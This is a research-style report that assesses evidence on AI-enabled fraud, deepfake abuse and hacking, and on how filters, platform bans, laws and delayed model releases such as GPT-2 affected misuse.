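| Kind of fraud | All reported losses in 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Employment | $363 million | Almost $13 million | 4% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
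| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI losses. The most publicized scam, a call in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, accounts for little more than $5 million. A few large thefts could greatly change some of these numbers. Arup lost about $25 million in Hong Kong in 2024, nearly as much as all American victims together lost in 2025 to business email compromise that they linked to AI.

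A complaint counts towards the AI total only if the victim mentions AI, and victims can rarely tell whether criminals used it. An email written by a language model looks like any other email, and cloned voices are just as hard to spot. Many victims don't yet know they are dealing with criminals. When an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% were unaware of the scam.

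The FBI believes the AI total is too low for this reason, and cites the gap between the $632 million in investment fraud linked to AI and the $8.6 billion in investment fraud overall. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* repeats the argument. The gap shows that victims seldom mention AI, but it would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI, so it cannot show how often criminals used it.

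The total may also include some complaints that do not belong in it. Fraudsters have long sold fake investments in whatever is fashionable, and a victim who put money into a non-existent "AI trading system" would naturally mention AI in the complaint. If the FBI's analysts count such cases, part of the $632 million comes from scams that used AI only as a sales pitch. Undercounting is probably the larger error, but nobody has measured either one.

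The Federal Trade Commission keeps a separate national database of complaints. It recorded $2.95 billion in losses to impostors in 2024, but its headline figures did not separate out losses involving AI. All these totals leave out losses that people never report. AARP, the American association for older people, thinks the totals represent only a fraction of real losses.

Forecasts from companies that sell protection against fraud are often much higher. The best known is from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The starting figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023, with or without AI. Growth at the predicted 32% a year would bring losses to about $21 billion in 2025, almost exactly what the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year. Deloitte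 may therefore have predicted the growth of online fraud quite well, but its $40 billion is not the cost of AI.

Security vendors also report steep rises in the number of deepfakes they block. Those figures depend on how many customers the vendor has and how its detector works, and outsiders can seldom check either. A company whose sales depend on fear of deepfakes also has a reason to publish its most alarming number. It is better to set such figures aside, though some may be right.

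### Software flaws and break-ins

The clearest change in cybersecurity figures in 2026 is the rise in known software flaws. The year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit can rise sharply even if the share they exploit stays steady. If they exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, the total would be 1,400, at least twice as many as in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the view of British officials in November that exploitation had not yet risen to match the surge in discoveries. The two figures may reflect different measures or periods, and exploitation can go unnoticed for months.

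The number of recorded flaws measures discovery. It rises whenever defenders use AI to find a flaw so that they can repair it. Break-ins through familiar weaknesses such as exposed passwords, like those in Britain that autumn, do not raise it.

Counts of actual attacks are weaker evidence. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of just over $32 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The agency has long cautioned that its ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs, which can cost a hospital or factory far more than the ransom. Many companies also choose not to report attacks. The brochure lists another $435 million in losses from data breaches at organisations. Neither figure shows whether the attackers used a language model, and victims of a break-in are even less likely to know this than victims of a phone scam, because they usually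 see only the damage.

### Connecting a rise to a release

The IWF's video count rose from 13 to 3,443 in the same year that companies released several capable open-weight video generators. The releases quite likely contributed to the rise. Older tools could do little more than swap faces in existing videos, the IWF's analysts saw offenders take up the new models, and a change in search methods alone is very unlikely to explain such a large increase. But the figures cannot show which model the offenders used, or how many videos they would have made if one of those companies had delayed its release.

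Other cases are much less clear. The REPORT Act, a 2024 American law, required companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as they already did with CSAM. In 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC credits the law with exposing trafficking that had gone unreported. If a popular chatbot had come out in the same month as the law, people could easily have blamed the chatbot for these increases.

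Amazon says it improved its scanning in 2026 and now has far fewer false matches. NCMEC's AI total for the year could therefore fall by hundreds of thousands, even if offenders generate more images than ever.

To distinguish a rise in misuse from a rise in reporting, researchers need a comparison group of similar cases that the new tool would not affect. A service like Report Remove could provide one, because it receives reports of both real and faked images. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it receives 1,000 reports of real images and 100 of fakes one year, then 1,500 and 300 the next. Reports of real images rose by half, perhaps because more children had heard of the service. The same growth would have raised reports of fakes from 100 to 150. The other 150 need a different explanation, and a new tool is a plausible one.

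A model released with weak safeguards would still be only a suspected cause of misuse until somebody knew which tools people had used. Companies that host models have logs, but they decide what to share. In 2025, more than half of xAI's reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened, though NCMEC says the reports improved in early 2026. For open-weight models, the best evidence is probably on the offender's own computer. Police who seize one could record which models and variants they find on it. They would not need to do this in every case, because a few hundred cases chosen at random would provide more information about the tools involved than a million automated reports.

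The categories also have to stay the same from year to year. Childlight recommends separating fully synthetic images from altered pictures of real children and from mixtures of the two. Adopting those categories would make new figures incomparable with earlier ones, unless hotlines counted under both the old and new rules for a year. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun a multi-year modernisation that would allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still choose how much to fill in.

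## What happened when tools were filtered, restricted or banned

When a company filters a model or a government blocks a website, researchers can compare misuse before and after the change. A drop in misuse of that tool is fairly easy to detect. To find out whether people stopped or just switched tools, researchers also have to measure misuse of the alternatives, which they have rarely done.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

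Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version. It trained both versions on LAION-5B, but removed adult images from the second version's training data with LAION's filter. The weights were again free to download. The release is therefore a fairly good test of filtering training data, although Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's description. The new encoder recognised fewer celebrities and artists.

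Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for sexual images and models based on each version.

| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image results for three sexual search terms | More than 179,345 | 128 |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, and one of the three terms reached that limit for version 1, so the real gap in images is even wider.

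Version 2 was unpopular for every purpose, so the 1,400-fold gap in the image counts overstates how much the filter cut sexual use. Based on the ratios in the last row, hobbyists had made about 76,000 non-sexual models from version 1 and only about 930 from version 2, a gap of roughly 80 times. For sexual models the gap was 199 times, about two and a half times as large. That factor of two and a half is a fairer estimate of how the filter changed the mix of models people made.

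The estimate may still be too low, because the filter could also have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had "abandoned" version 2 because it could not generate sexual content. Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which had more to do with the new text encoder. Nobody can now tell how many people left because it could not generate nudes and how many left for other reasons.

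The models that people did fine-tune for sexual content also seem to have got little use. Version 1 had almost five image results per sexual model, while version 2 had fewer than one. About 186 uploaders showed that fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, but few people did so when they had an easier option.

Users could still make sexual images with version 1 of Stable Diffusion, which they had already downloaded and which Stability AI could not recall. The filter made version 2 much less useful for sexual images, but it probably had little effect on how many such images people made. Stability AI was in effect competing with its own earlier product. In December 2022 it released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the first filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people.

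### MrDeepFakes, Civitai and 4chan

MrDeepFakes and Civitai were two of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes. In May 2025, MrDeepFakes, where people posted and commissioned videos, shut down after a service provider cut it off. The same month, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, following new regulations and pressure from payment processors.

No model developer took part in either decision. Payment companies have a lot of influence over sites like Civitai because a website that can't take cards may lose most of its income, while a processor loses very little by dropping one controversial customer. Competition between AI developers doesn't weaken that influence.

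The news site 404 Media called Civitai's ban a major blow to people making non-consensual AI pornography. Users then organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Users had posted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the previous December, so about one in seven reappeared. The true share may be smaller, since uploads presumably continued until the ban.

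But the models that reappeared may have been the ones people most wanted, and users had downloaded the "Celebrity" models almost 15 million times before the ban, so many did not need a new copy. Hugging Face was also slow to enforce its rules against sexual content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

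The ban probably did more to prevent new models than to remove old ones. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024. An archive preserves existing models of actresses, but someone who wants a model of a colleague now needs another training service or a powerful computer of their own.

Nobody appears to have counted sexual deepfakes across all the major sites before and after May 2025, so the total effect is unknown. Many sites remained online. In late September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women in public life (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They found that sexual fakes of eight members of the European Parliament, all women, were live on these sites.

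The evidence about where people went is somewhat better for a later closure. In May 2026 the web forum 4chan shut its "Adult Requests" board, which had been one of the busiest places to ask for fake nudes. In the same month, American platforms became legally responsible for removing such images on request. *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, published that September, examined what happened next on the forum's Technology board. Open Measures, which makes software for tracking harmful content online, worked on it with the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation.

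A search for 41 terms related to AI image-making found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September. The daily number rose in late June and jumped in early August. Users shared dozens of guides to running image models on their own computers. The guides rarely mentioned fake nudes of real people, but the discussions underneath regularly attracted people who wanted to make them.

Some users clearly turned to making images privately, but it is much harder to tell how many. The count of posts starts on 20 May, so it includes few or none from before the board closed, and a popular new model could also have caused the jump in August. Many of the posts were about harmless uses.

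Moving from requesting fakes to making them also changes who can take part. On a request board, one skilled person can make fakes for dozens of people who know nothing about the software. If the board closes, each of them has to learn the software, find another maker or give up. Open Measures could see the people who came to the Technology board to learn, but not those who gave up, because they left no posts.

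### Grok's restrictions

X and xAI restricted Grok's image tools in several steps after users flooded the network with sexualised pictures around New Year 2026, but after each step there was still another way to make such pictures.

| Date in 2026 | New restriction | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users could get pictures from Grok's public account on X | Anyone could use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own app and website |
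| 14 January | X announced that users could no longer put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users and people using the separate app or website could still do it |
| 19 March | The image tool on Grok's app and website became available only to subscribers | Subscribers kept access |

The two main counts of Grok's output both end on 8 January, the day the first restriction began, so they show the scale of the problem but not how much it later shrank. A separate analysis for NBC News found 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour that day. The number of such images posted publicly must have fallen afterwards, because most X users don't pay for the service.

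The first restriction covered only Grok's public posts, perhaps one in 800 of the images that xAI's models were generating. But those were the images that appeared under a woman's own photograph, so stopping them reduced a particularly cruel form of harassment, even if the same users went on making pictures in the app.

Having to pay may also have deterred some people, but xAI continued to offer the feature to paying customers. A company trying mainly to protect the people in the photographs would have started with the block on revealing clothing and applied it everywhere.

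That block had gaps. CBS News reported on 26 January that X and Grok still let users digitally undress people without their consent. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. Neither report includes a count comparable to the 200,000 or more sexualised pictures a day in early January.

Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines restored access after five days, Malaysia after 12 and Indonesia after 22. Malaysia's decision to restore access followed new safeguards, and the Philippine government said that xAI had agreed to remove particular tools.

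Japan's government met X's local subsidiary on 9 January, gave it written questions and asked for improvements. Japan's AI law has no explicit penalties, and a week later the minister responsible said X had not replied. The contrast with the Philippines suggests that xAI responded more readily to losing a whole market than to a polite request, although by then it had already announced its general restriction.

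The timing of that restriction also suggests that government pressure helped. Complaints about Grok undressing women dated back to May 2025. By 14 January 2026, two countries had blocked the service, Britain's prime minister had said that all options were on the table, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another that day. The company had many simultaneous reasons to act, so nobody can credit any single government, but months of complaints without a serious threat had achieved much less.

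Nobody has published a good estimate of how many users moved from Grok to another tool. Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok accounted for 12.7% of the mentions of video generators in their sample of sexual Reddit forums in November 2025, just before the scandal. Repeating that search now would show whether Grok's share of mentions has fallen and which models have gained.

### Duties on users and platforms

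Governments have put legal duties on people who make or share sexual deepfakes, the platforms that carry them, and the companies that supply the tools. The main new rules are below.

| Rule | Who must comply | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish NCII; platforms that receive removal requests | May 2025 for people, May 2026 for platforms |
| British offence of creating NCII | People who make it | Early 2026 |
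| Ofcom's measures on intimate images | Platforms | Autumn 2026 |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers and providers of image generators | Passed in April 2025 |
| EU ban on nudification | Providers of AI systems and those who use them to make NCII or CSAM | 2 December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), whether real or synthetic. It does not prohibit making a fake nude of another adult and keeping it, so the 4chan users who turned to private image-making may not have violated the Act. Britain made it an offence to create such an image, even if nobody else sees it. But police will seldom learn about an image that stays on one person's computer, and neither law makes the software harder to get.

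Prosecutors have many possible cases when the images are public. Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok by 3 March 2026, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Such cases may deter other users. They affect xAI little, except perhaps by losing it some customers, because the defendant is the person who requested the image.

Platforms in the United States and Britain now have to remove reported images within 48 hours. This is an improvement for people who would once have waited weeks for an answer, but it is far too slow as a response to a poorly protected image generator. At the rate The New York Times estimated in January, Grok could have posted another 400,000 sexualised images in the time X had to remove one. Each woman pictured would also have to find the image and report it herself.

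In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told platforms that they would soon have to prevent such images from circulating, rather than just respond to complaints. They had only a few weeks to prepare, and their new measures are too recent to assess.

The European Union has no fixed deadline for removal. Shultz and colleagues point out that the strictest duties in its Digital Services Act, such as assessing risks to women, apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. Most of the sites they searched were small, and many operated from outside the EU. Victims can complain under privacy law instead, but they first have to find the image and work out who runs the site.

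Platform duties burden the developer of a weakly protected model mainly when the same company owns the platform. X has to deal with the pictures that Grok posts there, so xAI's weak filters create work and legal risk for its own group. A developer that only publishes weights can leave platforms to deal with what its model produces.

### Duties on developers

Arkansas was early to make AI developers share liability for deepfakes. Under Act 827, the state's attorney general can sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". Developers therefore risk having to pay damages for a careless release, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. However, collecting damages from a developer in another country would be difficult, and Arkansas is a small part of any AI company's market.

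*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, prohibits companies from supplying systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make CSAM. The provider of a general image generator also breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system without major technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

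The regulation's introduction gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning training data, teaching a model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, and responding to reports of abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also correct, within reason, misuse they observe or hear about.

The EU standard refers to the state of the art, so it compares models with the best available protection, whereas developers who argue from marginal risk compare them with what rivals already offer. Under the EU standard, if one company finds a better safeguard, its competitors may have to adopt something as good, so a careful developer gives up less of an advantage by going first.

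Under the rule, Stable Diffusion's original filter would probably fail because users could switch it off. Version 2.0 would be easier to defend, because users first had to fine-tune it to produce what it had not learned. But a regulator might not regard fine-tuning as a major technical change now that people can train an adapter in 15 minutes.

It is less certain how the ban applies to model weights alone. The ban covers AI *systems*, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, alongside others such as a user interface. A nudify app built on an open-weight model is plainly a system, but the company that uploaded the weights may argue that it supplied only a component. The regulation mentions open-source releases only when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable. Shultz and colleagues urged the EU to cover misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

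The ban also leaves out much of what happened on X. It applies to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it does not cover an ordinary bikini picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included swimwear and underwear in its estimate of 3 million sexualised Grok images, and many of those would probably be lawful under this rule. Canadian members of parliament took a broader approach in 2026 by amending a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images.

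The EU ban covers people who make images only if they use a system for that purpose, and the AI Act's general definitions exclude personal, non-professional use. A schoolboy who uses an app to create a fake nude image of a classmate would therefore mostly be subject to national criminal law, while the app's provider would be subject to the EU ban.

Providers can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify app with sales of €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000. In the earlier two-firm example, the careless firm has sales of 70, so a 7% fine would cost it about 5, half of what it saves by skipping safeguards.

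The fine is therefore a serious threat to a company the size of SpaceX, but not to the small firms that run most nudify apps. Losing their website, payment processor or place in an app store would hurt those firms far more.

### The first days of the EU ban

On the morning the EU's ban on nudify tools took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth operated under Estonian law and appeared to have been taken down.

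Mantzarlis and a co-author also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture for its content. Eight began undressing the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. To comply with the law, the sites mostly relied on warnings and on tick-boxes where users declare that they have consent, similar to those voice cloning companies use.

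The test probably did not catch any site breaking the new law, because the person in the picture did not exist. Using a real woman's photograph without her consent would have been unethical. The researchers suggest letting regulators see how the sites process uploads, or creating a legally protected way to test them with photographs that volunteers donate. Without such access or protection, a site can claim to have a check that outsiders cannot test.

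At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, one of Alibaba's open-weight models. If the label is accurate, this is a rare direct link between a nudify service and a particular developer's release. The sites also depended on Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and the researchers found advertisements on Meta's platforms for the business behind one of the sites.

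Regulators may find those larger companies easier to reach than the sites' owners. The European Commission has started by asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach people through their services, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the country's Green party, which campaigned for the ban (Grüne, 2026). The Commission was also still consulting on guidelines for applying it, with a deadline of 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) from Techkoll, a Swedish news site that uses AI to write its articles.

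A test on the first morning of the ban can show almost nothing about its eventual effect, but it does provide a useful baseline. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. If visits from the EU fall over the next few months while visits from elsewhere stay level, the ban will be the most likely reason. Researchers would also have to check for new sites with the same owners and for Europeans using software that makes them appear to be in another country.

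### Seized websites

Authorities have shut down some sites by seizing their web addresses. They seized that of CFAKE, a site for fake nudes of public figures, in June 2026, and prosecutors in New York State seized several more shortly before Shultz and colleagues ran their September search.

Nearly four months after the seizure, Google still returned results from CFAKE for the names of ten members of the European Parliament. It also returned results from sites in the New York cases for ten members. In total, 26 members had search results from sites that authorities had removed. The removals helped, because the pictures were no longer at those addresses. But anyone who searched for one of these politicians could still find her name beside a pornographic website, and a user looking for fakes would learn that somebody had made them.

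Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a website once authorities have seized it, so that victims don't have to request removal page by page. This would be cheap for a company like Google. The researchers also found pages linking 22 politicians' profiles to nudify apps, which the change would not affect.

The New York seizures are too recent to show whether the sites' users stopped or moved elsewhere. CFAKE has been gone for longer, but the search counted politicians with results, not visitors or new pictures. A seizure also has little effect on a developer's decision about safeguards, because the whole loss falls on the website's owner.

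### Cases against X and xAI

Regulators, prosecutors and victims in several countries are also trying to hold Grok's owners legally responsible for its weak safeguards. The table lists the main steps in 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom opened an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation |
| 15 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York |
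| 26 January | The EU announced an investigation |
| 3 February | French investigators searched X's Paris offices; Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation |
| February | Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation |
| March | Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, and so did the city of Baltimore |
| 20 April | Musk did not attend a hearing in Paris; prosecutors said they could continue without him |
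| June | Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had broken privacy law; the British MP Jess Asato sued |
| November | Virginia and Oregon sued |

New Mexico has also sued, naming Musk personally. Canada's finding is the clearest official conclusion so far. Ofcom could impose a heavier penalty, because British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Ofcom published an update, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), in October, nine months after the investigation began.

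That delay weakens the deterrent, because xAI gained users within days of the flood, while any fine will come a year or more later. A large fine or award of damages could still make xAI and any competitor considering a similar product more careful. The lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon are only weeks old, so it is too soon to predict how they will end.

The American lawsuits could have the greatest effect on future releases if courts treat Grok as a defective product. Some plaintiffs argue that the harm occurs when the system generates an image, so the company should answer for its design and safeguards. Removing a picture after a complaint would then no longer be enough to avoid liability. The owner of a hosted model would have a strong financial reason to test before launch whether it generates sexual images of real people. A developer of open weights could also argue in its defence that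 somebody else altered the model, ran it and chose how to use the result.

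## What slower releases would have changed

Delaying a release prevents only the misuse that people could not carry out with other tools in the meantime. To estimate that amount, researchers have to compare what happened with an imagined alternative. The firm might have released the same model later while its rivals carried on, every firm with a similar model might have waited, or the firm might have launched on the same date with stronger safeguards.

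### A worked example

Suppose people commit 1,000 incidents of abuse a month with a new image generator, and half of these would have happened anyway with existing tools. If the developer waits 12 months but a rival releases an equivalent model after three, the delay averts

3 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 1,500 incidents.

If all firms wait 12 months, the delay averts 12 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 6,000 incidents. If schools, platforms and police use that year to build defences that cut incidents by 100 a month for two years, those defences avert another 2,400. These numbers are invented. The table shows how the first two results change when one assumption changes.

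| Change to the example | Averted if one firm waits | Averted if all firms wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Existing tools would have produced 90% of the incidents | 300 | 1,200 |
| The rival follows after one month | 500 | 6,000 |
| The rival follows after nine months | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| The wait lasts 24 months | 1,500 | 12,000 |

When one firm delays a release alone, the effect on misuse depends mostly on when a rival releases its model. The delay prevents misuse only until a rival enters the market, so it prevents none if one is already there. When all firms delay, the effect depends on how long they wait and how much abuse existing tools would have produced.

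The extra 2,400 counts only if the delay leads to defences that nobody would otherwise have built. If schools and police would have finished the same work on the same date without the delay, the 2,400 adds nothing, because the 6,000 already includes every added incident from the year before the defences were ready.

Suppose instead that the firm releases on time, with safeguards that stop 200 of the 500 added incidents each month. Over two years, the safeguards prevent 4,800 incidents if its rivals adopt them too. If a rival releases an unprotected model after three months and every abuser switches to it, the safeguards prevent only 600. If only half switch, the total is 2,700. Safeguards can therefore have a longer effect than a delay, but only if some people give up when a tool refuses them.

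### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI documented one slow release unusually well. It announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

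Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also gave early access to four research groups, which studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, how extremists might use the model, whether software could detect its output, and what biases it had. In May the company published sample texts from all four versions so that others could train detectors.

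OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but few had concrete plans, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage had attracted them. Some talked about spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing software for either.

Meanwhile, other people were copying OpenAI's model. A student in Munich built a replica but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that replication was feasible. In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI waited nine months, and a rival published about six months into that wait.

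The lack of visible misuse is better explained by the model being of little use to criminals than by the delay in releasing it, so the delay probably prevented few incidents. The Brown replica had been public since August, and OpenAI still reported no large-scale misuse in November. Solaiman and colleagues also noted that getting consistently convincing messages out of a language model took a lot of human supervision.

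OpenAI also had a limited view of how people used GPT-2. It acknowledged that state-sponsored groups and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. It published its final report alongside the full model, so the report could not cover what people later did with that version.

The delay probably helped researchers more than it helped potential victims. It gave outside groups time to work on detection, and several other developers released their own language models cautiously that year. But OpenAI mostly failed to find out how far other teams had got with their replicas. A developer deciding whether to wait usually lacks this information too, and it is the most important number in the worked example.

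### How soon rivals follow

OpenAI was still being cautious with DALL·E 2 when it lost its lead in image generation, because anyone could download Stable Diffusion four months after DALL·E 2's first users got access. OpenAI had almost no lead in voice cloning, because ElevenLabs opened its tool to the public within months of OpenAI building Voice Engine.

For language models, the lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of the time available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Hacking ability takes longer to spread, with a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI.

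The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar gap that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

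These figures depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag that matters for a new kind of misuse.

The lag also depends on what the leading companies do. Some developers improve their models through distillation, training them on the outputs of a better model. If open-weight developers rely on this, a leading company that withholds a model also slows its followers, and the delay prevents more misuse than the measured lag suggests.

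When an open-weight equivalent arrives, it may cost much less to use. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less earlier.

Persuading all developers to wait has become harder as their number has grown. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-3, which was exceptional in 2020. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

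### How much would have happened anyway

The other main input is the share of abuse that people would have committed with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that claims about the danger of open models often don't account for this. They want researchers to name a specific threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and then show what risk open models add. They also want researchers to consider how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and to state their uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked did not cover all of these points.

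They then tried the method on two kinds of misuse. For sexual deepfakes, they found that open models added considerable risk. Older tools had already done a lot of damage, and one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But fine-tuned open models let people without technical skill make images of a particular person. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and free tools for finding flaws had existed for years.

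The second judgement has held up poorly. British officials now attribute the speed and low cost of recent cyberattacks partly to cheap open models. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved, so this does not undermine their method. In practice, though, the clearest evidence of added risk comes from victims, when it is too late for the developer to take the weights back. A developer can partly address this problem by testing a maliciously altered copy before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

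Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are still useful once one unsafe model exists. They compare deepfakes with online piracy. Determined people can always find pirated material, but one study they cite concluded that removing links to it from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Another found that users moved towards legal copies when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors, and Kamachee and colleagues think small obstacles will discourage a lot of them too.

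The comparison is helpful, but weaker than the percentages make it look. A 12% rise in legal sales could correspond to a much larger or smaller percentage fall in piracy, depending on how much piracy there was. If people bought 100 copies and pirated 50, 12 extra sales could mean that about a quarter of the piracy stopped. If they pirated 300, it would be only 4%.

Piracy also has a legal substitute. Someone who can't find a film for free can rent it, but a boy who wants a fake nude of a classmate has to find another tool or give up. The piracy studies can't be used to tell whether he would give up more readily, because he was acting on a whim, or search harder, because nothing else will do. A single skilled person can also supply fakes to dozens of others, as happened on 4chan's request board, so discouraging most users may not reduce the number of images by the same proportion.

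The piracy studies also tested changes to search engines, which are most similar to hiding nudify apps from search results and app stores. They are weaker evidence that adding a filter to one more model would help while those apps remain easy to find. They are still good evidence against the assumption that everybody switches, which alone reduced the number of incidents prevented by safeguards from 2,700 to 600 in the worked example.

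### What the extra time is for

Some supporters of delay accept that dangerous capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models and restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models cost more to train every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that make them. But keeping a fixed ability from everyone would require ever more intrusive controls, because it gets cheaper to achieve every year. Toner therefore treats the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread as an "adaptation buffer" that society should use to prepare.

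Bernardi and colleagues sort the preparations by when they take effect. Some make an attack harder to attempt, some make an attempt less likely to succeed, and some limit the damage afterwards. A company could defend against tailored phishing emails by making its staff's contact details harder to find, training staff to spot suspicious messages, and planting misleading documents among its files so that stolen files are less useful.

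The history of sexual deepfakes suggests that a buffer can easily go unused. The Take It Down Act came nearly three years after Stable Diffusion, and the EU's ban on nudify tools took effect 19 months after the Act. A one-year delay in 2022 would have ended long before either measure, unless legislators had acted on a warning before the harm occurred. Legislators rarely act that early, though Toner thinks better forecasts of specific capabilities would help.

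Harris told senators in 2024 that "the horses have not left the barn", because many harmful uses of AI, such as realistic real-time deepfakes, were still to come. He was right that there was still time to prepare, but there was little time for voice cloning, which was already cheap and easy to do in real time a year later.

Delay works better against hacking than against fake nudes, because defenders can repair the software. Suppose a new model makes 3,000 extra break-ins possible, all through flaws that defenders could use the model to fix within three months. Giving defenders the model three months before attackers get it would prevent all 3,000. Fake nudes don't depend on a flaw that anyone can fix, so the abuse begins whenever the tool is released.

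Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Giving defenders a head start in finding flaws would not have protected those users, because the fixes were already public. They needed faster updates, which Firefox's developers could work on before any such model was widely available.

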